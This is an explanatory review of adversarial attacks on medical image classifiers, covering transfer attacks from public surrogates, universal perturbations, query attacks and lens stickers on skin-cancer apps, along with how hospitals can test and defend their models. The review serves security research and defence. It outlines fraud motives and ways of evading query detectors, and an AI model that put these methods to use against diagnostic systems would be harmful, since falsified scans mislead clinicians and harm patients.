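A hospital with its own diagnosis system normally keeps the patient images, labels, trained parameters and preprocessing steps private, but other parts of the system are often easy to guess or download. Public datasets cover many of the same diseases. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo et al., 2020) used 88,702 photographs of the retina, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue, all from public collections. Developers also tend to choose from a few well-known network designs and start from parameters trained on ImageNet, because labelled medical images are scarce.

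Some patient images are also exposed. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. Anyone could open the images without hacking tools.

Unknown preprocessing can make an attack fail. Suppose a system shrinks an X-ray from 2,048 by 2,048 pixels to 256 by 256 by averaging. Each value that reaches the network is the mean of 64 original values. A perturbation that alternates between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ from pixel to pixel cancels out, while one made of uniform 8-by-8 blocks survives unchanged. Bortsova's group assume that the altered image goes straight into the network, so their results don't account for this difficulty.

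### Who might attack, and why

The usual motive for attacking a medical diagnosis system is money. Finlayson and Kohane (2018) argue in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that medicine may be uniquely susceptible to adversarial attacks because the healthcare economy creates incentives for fraud. Bortsova and colleagues describe how this could work in a fee-for-service system like the one in the United States, where some providers and insurers already manipulate diagnostic codes to influence payments. A provider could instead alter the scan so that the software confirms a more lucrative diagnosis. An auditor might find this alteration harder to detect than a false code. A company could also alter images in a clinical trial to make its drug or device look effective, a motive that *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* mentions too.

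Healthcare fraud and error together cost about 6% of world health spending, or $455 billion a year at 2013 levels, according to an estimate quoted by Bortsova's group.

*Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, summarises further reasons given by Finlayson's group. Government guidelines often require insurers to cover a procedure once a patient meets set criteria, so changing one reading may be enough to trigger a payment. Medical images are highly standardised, so a perturbation need not survive changes in lighting or position. Experts also disagree about borderline cases, which makes tampering with them hard to prove. Borderline images are probably also the easiest to attack, because the classifier's margin on them is small.

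These arguments show that attackers have an opportunity, which is weaker evidence than a documented case. Bortsova and colleagues describe adversarial fraud as a future possibility, and the ophthalmology example that *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* takes from Finlayson's group is hypothetical.

A dishonest clinic also has an advantage over an outsider because it holds its own patients' scans. These may come from the same kind of scanner as the target's training images, and the clinic may have enough of them to train a good surrogate. An outsider has to rely on public datasets or leaked images.

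### Shared starting weights, different patients and different designs

Finlayson and Kohane report highly successful black-box attacks on classifiers in three clinical domains. But according to Bortsova and colleagues, every earlier medical black-box study trained the surrogate on the same data as the target. They tested attacks in which the surrogate was trained on different data and the attacker could not query the target.

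Researchers trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks for three tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease that needs referral, finding 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and spotting breast cancer that has spread to lymph nodes. For each task, they split the development images by patient into two equal halves so they could train the surrogate and target on different patients. They then averaged the results of two attacks, the one-step sign method and PGD.

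The perturbation budget was about 2.5 of the 255 levels, far below the 8 or 16 common in ImageNet studies. The researchers chose the largest budget at which the perturbations still looked subtle in all three kinds of image, although they were already faintly visible on X-rays. They judged this by eye and say a blinded test with medical experts would be better. Noise of the same size, made by shuffling the perturbations, changed the results by at most 0.01.

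The table shows the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. Below 0.5, diseased images tend to get lower scores than healthy ones. A lower AUC means a stronger attack.

| Target and surrogate | Eye | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
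| **Target pretrained on ImageNet, no attack** | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained surrogate, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained surrogate, different design | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Surrogate trained from scratch, same design | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| **Target trained from scratch, no attack** | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Surrogate from scratch, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Surrogate from scratch, different design | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
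| Same design, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, different patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different design, half as many different patients | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Shared pretraining made the eye classifier much more vulnerable. When the target and surrogate had the same design and both started from ImageNet weights, the attack reduced the classifier's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, meaning that it ranked almost every positive case below the negative ones. A surrogate of the same design trained from scratch reduced the AUC only to 0.80. An attacker who guesses that the owner started from public weights can therefore make the attack much stronger by downloading the same weights for free and training a surrogate from them.

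Two pretrained networks of the same design start from identical parameters, which alone might make them similar. But pretraining also helped attacks transfer between the two designs, which share no parameters, so the networks probably keep some features from ImageNet. The effect was smaller for X-rays, and pretraining weakened transfer for lymph-node tissue. Bortsova and colleagues observe that pretraining helped the attacker most where it also helped the classifier most. It raised the classifier's AUC by 0.08 for eye images and 0.03 for X-rays, but did not raise it for tissue. A possible explanation is that networks keep more of their pretrained features when those features are useful for the task, although three tasks are too few to establish a rule.

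Training the surrogate on different patients weakened the attack on all three tasks when the surrogate and target had the same design. When the designs also differed, the attack on the eye classifier lost most of its effect, especially if the surrogate was trained on only half as many images. An attacker who had 19,514 retinal photographs and used a different design reduced the classifier's AUC only from 0.86 to 0.80.

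This mismatch is still mild, because both halves of the data came from the same public collection. In Suya's terms, the attacker had complete overlap. A private hospital dataset may differ in its scanners, its patients and how doctors labelled the images, so the real loss could be larger.

Bortsova's group also simulated a small private dataset by training the target models on a tenth of one half of the data, or about 3,900 eye images, 4,000 X-rays and 14,900 tissue images. The attacker had all of the other half.

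| Small private target | Eye | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pretrained, no attack** | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Pretrained surrogate, same design | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Pretrained surrogate, different design | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| **From scratch, no attack** | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Surrogate from scratch, same design | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Keeping the images private did little to protect the pretrained eye classifier, whose AUC still fell to 0.13 or 0.45. The pretrained X-ray classifier was much more robust. The attack hardly changed the AUC of the eye classifier trained from scratch, but that classifier was already poor, with an AUC of 0.61.

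The experiments leave out an important case, a pretrained target with a large private dataset. The attack on such an X-ray model might be as weak as it was on the small target, or closer to the strong attacks with shared data. A larger perturbation budget would also help the attacker. In the X-ray tests with shared data and no pretraining, tripling the budget lowered the AUC under PGD from 0.57 to 0.45, but it also made the noise easier to see. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without white-box access, although earlier white-box tests had suggested that they were easier targets than ordinary image classifiers.

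### Universal perturbations from ordinary photographs

A medical classifier that starts from an ImageNet network and changes little during fine-tuning may react to photographs much as it does to scans. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, tested whether an attacker could exploit this to build a universal perturbation without any medical images.

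The researchers fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet to recognise seven kinds of skin lesion, four classes of retinal scan, and pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their algorithm starts with a blank pattern and works through 100,000 randomly chosen photographs. For a given photograph, it uses the medical model's gradient to compute a one-step sign perturbation, adds this to the pattern, and trims the result to the allowed size. The researchers then add the finished pattern to medical images that the algorithm has never used.

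For skin and chest images, the researchers limited the pattern's overall length to 4% of the length of an average image. That is a typical change of about 7 levels per value on a skin image and 5 on a chest X-ray, based on the average lengths in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021). At this size, patterns made from photographs changed Inception V3's answer on about 80% of skin images and 50% of X-rays. For retinal scans, the limit was about 20 levels per value, and the fooling rate was between 40% and 60%.

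The 50% fooling rate for X-rays understates the harm, because the network missed most of the pneumonia. Half of the test images showed pneumonia, and the pattern made the network label nearly all the images normal. The healthy images kept their label, so they didn't count as fooled.

The errors went in this direction because the unaltered X-ray classifier labelled about 80% of the photographs as pneumonia. The algorithm tries to change as many labels as possible, and the easiest way to do so was to push images towards "normal". Minagi and colleagues also made targeted patterns, which give the attacker some control over the label. With the ImageNet photographs, a pattern aimed at "normal" succeeded on 97.6% of X-rays for Inception V3, while one aimed at "pneumonia" succeeded on only 60.0%. Random noise scored 55.7% and 45.0% respectively, mainly because about half the images already belonged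 to each class.

For skin images, the pattern made from photographs and aimed at melanoma succeeded on 97.1% of pictures with Inception V3 and 96.0% with ResNet50, but only 10.5% with VGG16, hardly better than noise. The success of such a targeted pattern can therefore depend heavily on which medical model it is used against.

Minagi and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the medical model's gradients, so it is not a true black-box attack. It works without medical data but still requires access to the model. They suggest that an attacker might estimate the missing parameters, since so many medical models are built from the same public networks, but they did not test this. Bortsova's results make the idea plausible for eye images but less so for lymph-node tissue.

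Minagi's group repeated the test on Inception V3 models trained from scratch, with perturbations twice as large. The fooling rate was 50.0% for skin images and 22.2% for X-rays, compared with 7.3% and 0.4% for random noise, so avoiding ImageNet weights reduced the vulnerability but did not remove it. Training from scratch did not reduce the X-ray model's accuracy (97.8%, against 97.6% with pretraining), but it lowered the skin model's accuracy from 87.7% to 79.2%. For retinal scans, it gave no protection against an attacker who had photographs instead of medical data. At the doubled size, perturbations made from photographs fooled the model on 75.3% of scans, and those made from the training images fooled it on 74.5%.

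### Universal perturbations from queries

Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, replaced the gradients with queries. Their attacker has a set $X$ of medical images and sees the probability that the target gives to each class. The search begins with a blank pattern $\delta$, picks a coarse wave pattern at random, and adds or subtracts a small amount of it to get $\delta'$. It keeps the change if

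$$\sum_{x \in X} p\big(C(x) \mid x+\delta'\big) \;<\; \sum_{x \in X} p\big(C(x) \mid x+\delta\big) .$$

Here $C(x)$ is the label the target gave the unaltered image $x$, and $p$ is the probability it now gives that label. Suppose these probabilities are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 for three X-rays, and a change makes them 0.85, 0.83 and 0.60. The sum falls from 2.40 to 2.28, so the attacker keeps the change even though the target has become more confident about the second image. The attacker doesn't need to know the true diagnoses.

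For most of the tasks and networks, the success rate was between 40% and 90%. The next table compares this attack's fooling rates on Inception V3 with those of the earlier attacks, using the same 4% limit on the pattern's length.

| What the attacker has | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and the training images (Hirano and colleagues) | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| Gradients and photographs (Minagi and colleagues) | About 80% | About 50% |
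| All scores and some medical images (Koga and Takemoto) | 78.8% | 41.8% |
| None of these, only random noise (Hirano and colleagues) | 14.1% | 2.4% |

Query-based attacks did almost as well as gradient-based attacks on photographs, but they need many queries. Koga and Takemoto allowed 5,000 steps, each of which can require two queries per image. That comes to as many as 2 million queries for their 200 X-rays and 10 million for their 1,000 skin lesion images. They argue that the number of queries matters little because the finished pattern works on new images without further queries. That is reasonable if the attacker wants to alter thousands of scans, but it doesn't help if the service blocks the account before the pattern is finished.

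The attacker also needs medical images. Koga and Takemoto took theirs from the target's test set, so the two sets overlapped completely, though fewer images were sometimes enough. With 100 skin images, the fooling rate on new images was above 50% for Inception V3 and VGG16, and about 30% for ResNet50. Minagi's results suggest that photographs might work here too, but the researchers did not combine the two methods.

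The query attack tended to produce false alarms, which would help a clinic that wants to bill for an illness, whereas the patterns from photographs tended to hide disease. When Koga and Takemoto targeted "pneumonia", they reached success rates of 91.8% to 97.6% on the three X-ray networks. When they targeted "normal", they reached 97.4% on VGG16 but only 67.1% on Inception V3, and did no better than noise on ResNet50.

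Takemoto is an author of all three studies in the table, which used the same medical datasets, so independent tests would be valuable. Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025) provide some support in *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, where they report that three black-box attacks reliably degraded convolutional networks on clinically relevant skin images. The random noise in the table is a weak test of an attacker with nothing at all, because drawn circles and procedural noise did far better than random noise on ImageNet networks. Takemoto's group did not include either in these comparisons.

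### Stickers on a phone camera

The attacks so far alter the image file, which an attacker can't do if an app takes its pictures directly from the camera. In *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, Oda and Takemoto (2025) instead printed 25 faint coloured dots on transparent film and stuck it over the lens, where it could pass for a protective cover. The dots act as a universal perturbation because they affect every picture the camera takes.

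To choose the dots' positions and colours, they trained 11 surrogates on 7,000 skin-lesion images from the public ISIC 2018 dataset. In digital tests between these networks, dots computed on ResNet-18 caused errors on an average of 83.5% of images. Randomly placed dots gave error rates of 15% to 25%, about the same as no dots. The best patterns transferred well between networks trained on the same data.

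The researchers then tested the stickers on three public apps without access to their models. One app reports only whether a lesion is melanoma, and another distinguishes seven classes. The third covers more than 50 skin conditions and, according to its developer, complies with European medical-device rules. The researchers used the apps to photograph ISIC test images on a monitor. The table shows the error rates for melanoma images with the ResNet-18 sticker. The last column includes only images that the app classified correctly without a sticker.

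| App | No sticker | With sticker | With sticker, first correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or not | 33% | 83% | 76.1% of 67 |
| More than 50 conditions | 60% | 85% | 87.5% of 8 |
| Seven classes | 15% | 60% | 52.9% of 17 |

Oda and Takemoto put the attack's success rate on melanoma at 50% to 80%. Some of the total error existed before the attack, and the sticker could cause new errors on only eight of the images tested on the second app. Skin-cancer apps also miss many melanomas in ordinary use. The medical review *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma* cites studies in which apps classed nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk.

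The sticker hardly changed the apps' error rates on pictures of harmless moles, which went from 8% to 6%, stayed at 25%, and fell from 15% to 10%. The attack therefore mainly makes the apps miss cancer. Oda and Takemoto suggest that a patient might use it to avoid an expensive consultation, or a competitor to discredit an app.

It is unclear how much of the effect comes from the careful placement of the dots. The researchers tested random dots digitally but did not put a random sticker on the phones, so any film that tints or blurs the picture might make the apps miss melanomas. The results give some reason to suspect this. Dots computed on MobileNetV3 were among the weakest in the digital tests, with an average error rate of about 45%, roughly half that of the ResNet-18 dots. Yet on the three apps they led to melanoma error rates of 73%, 70% and 60%, not far below the 83%, 85% and 60% for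 ResNet-18. If placement mattered as much on the phones as it did digitally, the gap would probably be larger.

The apps' training data are also unknown. ISIC is a popular public source, so the developers may have used it too. In that case, the attackers' surrogates were trained on the same data as the apps, and the test is weaker evidence about apps trained on private images.

### One chest X-ray classifier under three kinds of access

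Suppose a hospital has fine-tuned an ImageNet network on its own X-rays to report "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". An attacker wants to justify a payment by making it report pneumonia on a healthy patient's X-ray. Because there are only two classes, any error on this image is the one the attacker wants, so a targeted attack is no harder than an untargeted one.

In the first case, the attacker can submit only one file and never sees the answer. The most promising approach is to fine-tune several public networks on public chest X-rays, find a perturbation that fools all of them, and submit the result. Whether this would work is uncertain. In Bortsova's experiments, the attack cut the X-ray model's AUC from 0.78 to 0.31 when the models shared data, starting weights and design, but only from 0.69 to 0.62 with a small private target and a different design. These averages can't be converted into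 the chance that one file will succeed, and a borderline X-ray's diagnosis would be easier to change than a clearly healthy one's. A test on a model from another hospital, with its real preprocessing in place, would settle the matter.

If the attacker can't obtain enough X-rays, the remaining options are a prototype auto-encoder trained on about 20 images, CLIP with the names of the diseases, or a drawn pattern. The tests in earlier sections used everyday photographs and faces, so these methods' success rates may not apply to X-rays. CLIP in particular may not recognize pneumonia on an X-ray well enough for the attack to work.

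A public model pretrained on medical images might be a better surrogate than any of these. If the hospital had built its model from the same public one, the two models' features might still be similar, as seems to have happened with ImageNet weights and eye images. Bortsova's and Minagi's experiments used only ImageNet weights, so they don't measure how large the advantage would be. Minagi and colleagues raise the possibility that pretraining on medical images could instead protect a model against patterns made from photographs, but they didn't test this.

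In the second case, the hospital offers a remote service that accepts files and returns only the label. The attacker can now test a perturbation before using it. If each of ten perturbations independently had a 20% chance of success, at least one would work 89% of the time. Real perturbations tend to fail on the same images, so the figure would be lower in practice, but even a few queries help considerably.

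An attacker who can make more queries can have the service label public X-rays and train a substitute on the answers. The attacker can also run a label-only search such as HopSkipJump, starting from any public X-ray that the service labels as pneumonia. Koga and Takemoto leave label-only feedback to future work, and their method does not carry over directly, because most small steps would change none of the 200 labels. The query counts given earlier for label-only searches come from tests on photographs, and attacking a two-class X-ray model could take more queries or fewer.

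In the third case, anyone can use the classifier through an app. If the app accepts image files and shows probabilities, an attacker can use Square Attack or Koga and Takemoto's search, limited mainly by the app's speed. Two of the skin apps took two to three minutes per image. At two and a half minutes each, 1,000 queries would take 42 hours and 2 million would take nine and a half years. The third app answered within seconds, and at three seconds each, 2 million queries would take 69 days.

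If the app accepts only camera pictures, the attacker would need something like the sticker. The evidence for stickers comes from colour pictures of skin and may not apply to X-rays, which are grey and whose diagnosis may depend on faint differences in shading. A useful test would be to photograph X-rays with an optimised sticker, a random sticker and no sticker.

An app may expose its model's parameters as well as its answers. The melanoma-only app in Oda and Takemoto's study runs entirely on the phone, so the parameters are on a device that the user controls. If an attacker extracted the parameters of an X-ray app built this way, they would have white-box access and could use Minagi's method with only ordinary photographs.

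## How should a private model be tested and defended?

The owner of a private model can attack it better than anyone else can, because they have its parameters and training data and can query it without limit. By giving up these advantages one at a time, they can measure how much less effective an attack is without each one.

### A test for each kind of access

For the no-query setting, the owner computes all the altered images before sending each one to the target once. The surrogates should range from very similar to very different. For a chest X-ray classifier, the closest would be a network trained on the hospital's own images, followed by one trained on public X-rays, then an ImageNet network attacked through its features, and finally a drawn pattern that needs no model. The gap between the first two results shows how much it helps to keep the training images secret.

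The owner has to fix the attack and its settings before seeing any of the target's outputs. Mao's group tried 180 settings on commercial services. If an owner did the same and reported only the best result, the test would assume that the attacker could pick the best setting, which requires querying the target.

Using only the model's predicted labels, the owner can run HopSkipJump and a random search such as Sign Flip, and record the share of images fooled after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The resulting curve shows what a given query limit would prevent. Some runs should start from a perturbation computed on a public model, because starting from one computed on CLIP greatly shortened Sign Flip's search. If users see probabilities, the owner should add Square Attack and give it exactly the output users get, including the rounding and number of classes.

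The owner also knows which public model the private one came from. To test the risk from this shared ancestor, they can train two surrogates of the same design on the same images, one starting from the ancestor's weights and the other from different public weights. The difference in attack success between the two surrogates shows how much an attacker gains by guessing the ancestor correctly. If the owner changed the ancestor's layers very little, an attack on the ancestor's features may work without training a surrogate.

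The reference for the worst case is a white-box test, usually AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. AutoAttack can prove that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because finding the worst perturbation exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size. The test should also include a gradient-free search, because Square Attack found many errors that PGD had missed in one of Mądry's networks.

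In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 14 black-box attacks on nine ImageNet networks that other researchers had hardened, to check whether white-box results predict black-box ones. Networks that resisted AutoAttack better generally resisted the black-box attacks better too. The exception was an ensemble of a hardened network and an ordinary one. It ranked second against AutoAttack, but against seven of the black-box attacks it did worse than networks with much simpler protection. Djilani and colleagues suggest that its ordinary network shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogates that attackers use. The no-query test is therefore still necessary when a model has a good white-box result.

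### What makes a comparison fair

An owner has to decide which attacks to run, and published rankings can mislead. Suya and colleagues found that some claims did not hold once every attack had the same resources. For example, Tashiro and co-workers had compared ODS-RGF, their query attack guided by four surrogates, with Square Attack, which uses none. When Suya's group reran the comparison, ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average, about half as many as Square Attack alone. But Square Attack needed only 117 when it was run after a transfer attempt with the same four surrogates. This combination failed on no pictures, while ODS-RGF failed on 2.3%.

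A comparison should also include attacks that ignore some of the available information. Comparison with Sign Flip, which uses only labels, revealed how poor the existing attacks that use the top score are.

Attacks can also rank differently when they are given equal running time. Researchers usually give transfer attacks the same number of steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks, although an attacker cares about how long they take. Suya's group compared two variants of the iterated sign method, SMI-FGSM and MIDI-FGSM, in targeted attacks on a DenseNet-201. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse after 100 steps, but it runs nearly twice as fast and did better when both attacks had 30 minutes per batch of images. Its success rate was below 20% at 40 steps, the number used in earlier work, and approached 80% with enough steps.

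An attacker who can't query the target has difficulty knowing when to stop. In these tests, the attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards. Against a hardened Inception v3, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the surrogates' loss kept increasing. The owner sees the target's answers and could pick the best stopping point afterwards. The owner should therefore report the result at a stopping point chosen in advance, as an attacker without queries would have to choose it.

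A comparison of attacks must use the same $\varepsilon$ for all of them and the same kind of cap on the perturbation, either on each value or on overall length. $\varepsilon$ must also be small enough to reveal differences between the attacks, since nearly all of them fool an ordinary network when it is large. Against a hardened network, the best and worst attacks in Suya's tests were up to about 30 points apart.

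Random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation provides a control. Suppose a diagnosis model reads 200 scans correctly, then misreads 30 of them after an attack and 12 after random noise. The attack's success rate is 15%, but random noise alone causes errors on 6%. With 200 scans, the margin of error is about 5 points, so a second attack that scores 18% isn't clearly stronger. For a medical model, the owner should also count missed disease and false alarms separately, because the universal perturbations and stickers tested so far often caused mainly one or the other.

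### Secrecy, shorter answers and query limits

Keeping the parameters secret is worthwhile because it rules out the strongest attacks. Li and colleagues argue that secrecy is not enough, even if the owner also hides the training data and limits queries, because their attack needed only 20 pictures. Secrecy protects even less when the model was trained starting from public weights, as Bortsova found with an eye classifier. Training from scratch avoids the shared weights but can make the model less accurate.

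Returning less information helps against query attacks, which succeed far less often within the same number of queries when the model returns only labels. If there are only two classes, the owner has to hide both scores to get this benefit, because a service that reports "pneumonia, 83%" also reveals that the other class has 17%. Doctors may need the score, though, so a hospital might show it on its own screens and return only the label to outside accounts.

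The owner can also distort the scores slightly without changing the label, so that a search based on the scores goes in the wrong direction. Djilani and colleagues cite one such defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers. It can't stop a label-only attack, which doesn't use the scores.

How much a query limit helps depends on what each answer contains. If an account may send 100 queries a day, Square Attack would usually finish within a day, since it needed an average of 73 queries to fool a ResNet-50 with score feedback. Sign Flip, which averaged 10,522 queries, would take about 105 days. But with the start from CLIP, half of the pictures would take at most 12 queries. No practical limit can stop a transfer attack, which sends only one image.

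Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider transfer attacks the most realistic threat because owners can keep their parameters secret and limit queries, while the training data usually come from public sources. But hospitals often train on private images, and if such a hospital also has loose query limits, query attacks may be the greater danger.

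### Detecting runs of similar queries

Most query attacks send long series of nearly identical images, which an operator can look for. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes several ways to do this. The oldest keeps a record for each account, turns every query into a short list of features and checks whether the lists are too similar. Blacklight instead computes a set of short codes, called hashes, from each image and raises an alarm when an image shares too many of them with other recent images.

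The third approach, boundary detection, is to monitor the target's answers for long runs in which the two most likely classes have almost equal probabilities, such as 51% and 49%. These runs are suspicious because searches such as HopSkipJump spend much of their time near the decision boundary, where the probabilities are this close. But an attacker who has reached the boundary may already be close to success.

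Legitimate users may also submit similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* notes that the first two approaches may flag stills from a security camera as an attack. A hospital would probably have the same problem with neighbouring slices of a CT scan or repeated X-rays of one patient. Raising the threshold to avoid these false alarms also makes real attacks harder to detect.

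Attackers who know about a detector can also adapt their attacks to evade it. In the tests in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), the detector Blacklight caught one competing label-only attack 95% of the time and the others every time. But the researchers also adapted their own attack to Blacklight, and that version could evade it. A high detection rate against unmodified attacks is therefore little evidence that a detector will stop a determined attacker. An owner should ask testers to study the detector before trying to evade it.

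Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss some threats. A transfer attack leaves no series of queries to detect, and an attacker who trains a substitute can send many images that don't resemble one another.

### Processing the input

Resizing, compression and randomness already hinder query attacks, so an owner can also use them deliberately as defences. Djilani and colleagues cite one defence that adds noise to each query and another that randomises the features inside the network. Randomising the features reportedly resists query attacks better than adding noise to the input, with little loss of accuracy.

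The protection from preprocessing can disappear once the attacker accounts for it. According to Djilani's summary, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini found in 2023 that preprocessing makes query attacks about seven times less effective when the attacker ignores it. They then built attacks that account for it and easily overcome it. A hospital's resizing step may stop an outsider who doesn't know about it, but the owner should test the model against an attacker who does.

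Earlier defences that tried to hide or distort a network's gradients failed in the same way (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025, *Defense That Attacks*). Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but Fenaux and colleagues consider them often impractical because they need so much computation.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the network itself by training it on attacked images. Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training makes the average of the worst loss within the budget small:

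$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

For each batch of images, the owner first runs PGD on the current network to find allowed perturbations that approximately maximize the loss. They then update the parameters so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. For the next batch, they run a new attack on the updated network.

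Adversarial training with ten steps of PGD needs about eleven backward passes per update instead of one. Awad's group used a faster version called free adversarial training, which uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the parameters. It repeats every batch four times so that the perturbation can build up.

Hardening a model makes black-box attacks much less successful. Djilani and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a hardened one, using 13 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They counted every change of label as a success. Square Attack, the strongest attack against the hardened network, succeeded 16% of the time, down from 79% against the ordinary one. Against the most robust network in the study, a Swin transformer trained with much more varied data, Square Attack succeeded 8.65% of the time and every other attack less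 than 2%. The transfer attacks in these tests used surrogates trained on ImageNet itself, so an attacker without such surrogates would probably do no better.

Adversarial training protects a model only against perturbations of about the size used in training. Awad and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121 with a perturbation budget of two levels, and its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell quickly as perturbations exceeded that budget.

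| Attack budget, in levels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.5% | 48.0% | 33.3% | 21.5% | 13.3% | 8.1% |

Li's group found a similar limit when they attacked an adversarially trained ResNet. The prototype attack, which learns from at most 20 pictures, reduced the model's accuracy to 39.24%, compared with 54.12% when the attack used an ordinary small classifier trained on the same pictures. The paper's main experiments use budgets of 20 levels or more, compared with 4 in Djilani's main tests. The result shows that adversarial training doesn't remove the no-query threat when the attacker can make large changes, but it leaves open how well the attack would work at a small budget.

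Hardening can also make a model less accurate on ordinary images. The hardened ImageNet networks collected by Fenaux's group averaged 71.66% accuracy on unaltered pictures, compared with 75.78% for the ordinary networks. The two groups contain different designs, so the 4-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of hardening. Djilani and colleagues argue that very large networks with enough varied data no longer lose accuracy this way, but a hospital with a few thousand scans may not have that option. It would have to decide whether protection from a rare attack justifies extra errors on everyday patients, and measure both on its own images.

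### Do hardened models make better surrogates?

An attacker can download hardened networks too and compute perturbations on them. Three studies tested whether this helps, and they disagree about ordinary targets.

Djilani's group found that surrogates work best when they have the same kind of training as the target. Ordinary surrogates beat hardened ones by an average of 35.19 percentage points against an ordinary ResNet-50, but hardened surrogates did better by 6.42 points against hardened targets. For example, BASES, an attack that uses the target's outputs to adjust how much weight each of several surrogates gets, fooled the strong Swin transformer on 1.26% of pictures with ordinary surrogates and on 12.55% after the researchers added hardened ones. The gradients of hardened targets also aligned better with those of hardened surrogates than with those of ordinary ones.

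Fenaux and colleagues reached the same conclusion with nine attacks and 181 networks. But Awad used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, and found that hardened surrogates did better against both kinds of target. The table compares the ImageNet results. The last two rows give the better surrogate type's advantage in percentage points.

| | Djilani and colleagues | Fenaux and colleagues | Awad and colleagues |
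|---|---|---|---|
| Attack budget | 4/255 | 4/255 | 16/255 |
| Hardened models | Mostly strong public ones | Public ones, from weak to strong | Own models, trained at 2/255 |
| Ordinary target | Ordinary surrogate, by 35.2 | Ordinary surrogate, by 25 to 28 | Hardened surrogate, by 6.3 |
| Hardened target | Hardened surrogate, by 6.4 | Hardened surrogate, by 1.7 to 2.7 | Hardened surrogate, by 34.9 |

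The attack budget is a likely reason for the disagreement. A hardened network ignores many of the fragile features that Ilyas's group described, so a perturbation computed on it must change sturdier features, such as visible shapes. A budget of four levels per value leaves little room for that. Ordinary surrogates do better at this budget because perturbations computed on them change the fragile features that an ordinary target still uses. A budget of sixteen levels may be enough to damage features that both kinds of network rely on.

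The degree of hardening also differs. Awad's four hardened surrogates kept 7% to 14% accuracy under PGD at 4 levels, so they were only mildly robust and may have kept many ordinary features. Djilani's group describe their networks as extremely robust and leave mild hardening to future work. None of the three studies varied both the budget and the strength of the surrogate's hardening, so they don't show how much each contributes.

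Awad and colleagues also conclude that hardened models are especially vulnerable to one another, though their evidence is weaker than it looks. Attacks built on hardened surrogates left hardened targets with 13.16% accuracy and ordinary targets with 26.58%, but the hardened networks were less accurate to begin with. Their accuracy was mostly between 55% and 70%, while ordinary versions of such networks usually score higher. Comparing surrogates on the same targets, as the table does, avoids this problem.

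Owners should run the no-query test with both ordinary and hardened surrogates. Fenaux's group found that testing a hardened model with only ordinary surrogates can understate the damage by a factor of up to 3.73. However, all three studies used surrogates trained for the target's own task, so they don't show whether a hardened public model helps an attacker whose target has different classes.

### Should the owner hide the defence?

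If attackers do best by matching the target's training, an owner might gain by not revealing whether the model is hardened. Fenaux and colleagues estimated this gain with game theory. For VNI-FGSM, another iterated transfer attack, they measured these average error rates on ImageNet:

| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

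An owner who openly uses a hardened model should expect an error rate of 36.41%, because the attacker will choose a hardened surrogate. If the owner secretly uses an ordinary model 21.53% of the time, the error rate is 36.07% with either surrogate, which is 0.34 percentage points lower. Across nine attacks and two datasets, secrecy helped in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points.

Hardening the model matters far more than secrecy. An owner who openly used an ordinary model would face a 58.16% error rate in this example. The small benefit of secrecy also depends on sometimes running the less protected model, which a hospital would find hard to justify. It seems better to tell customers and regulators how the model is protected and keep secret only the details an attacker could use.

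### What the law asks of medical AI

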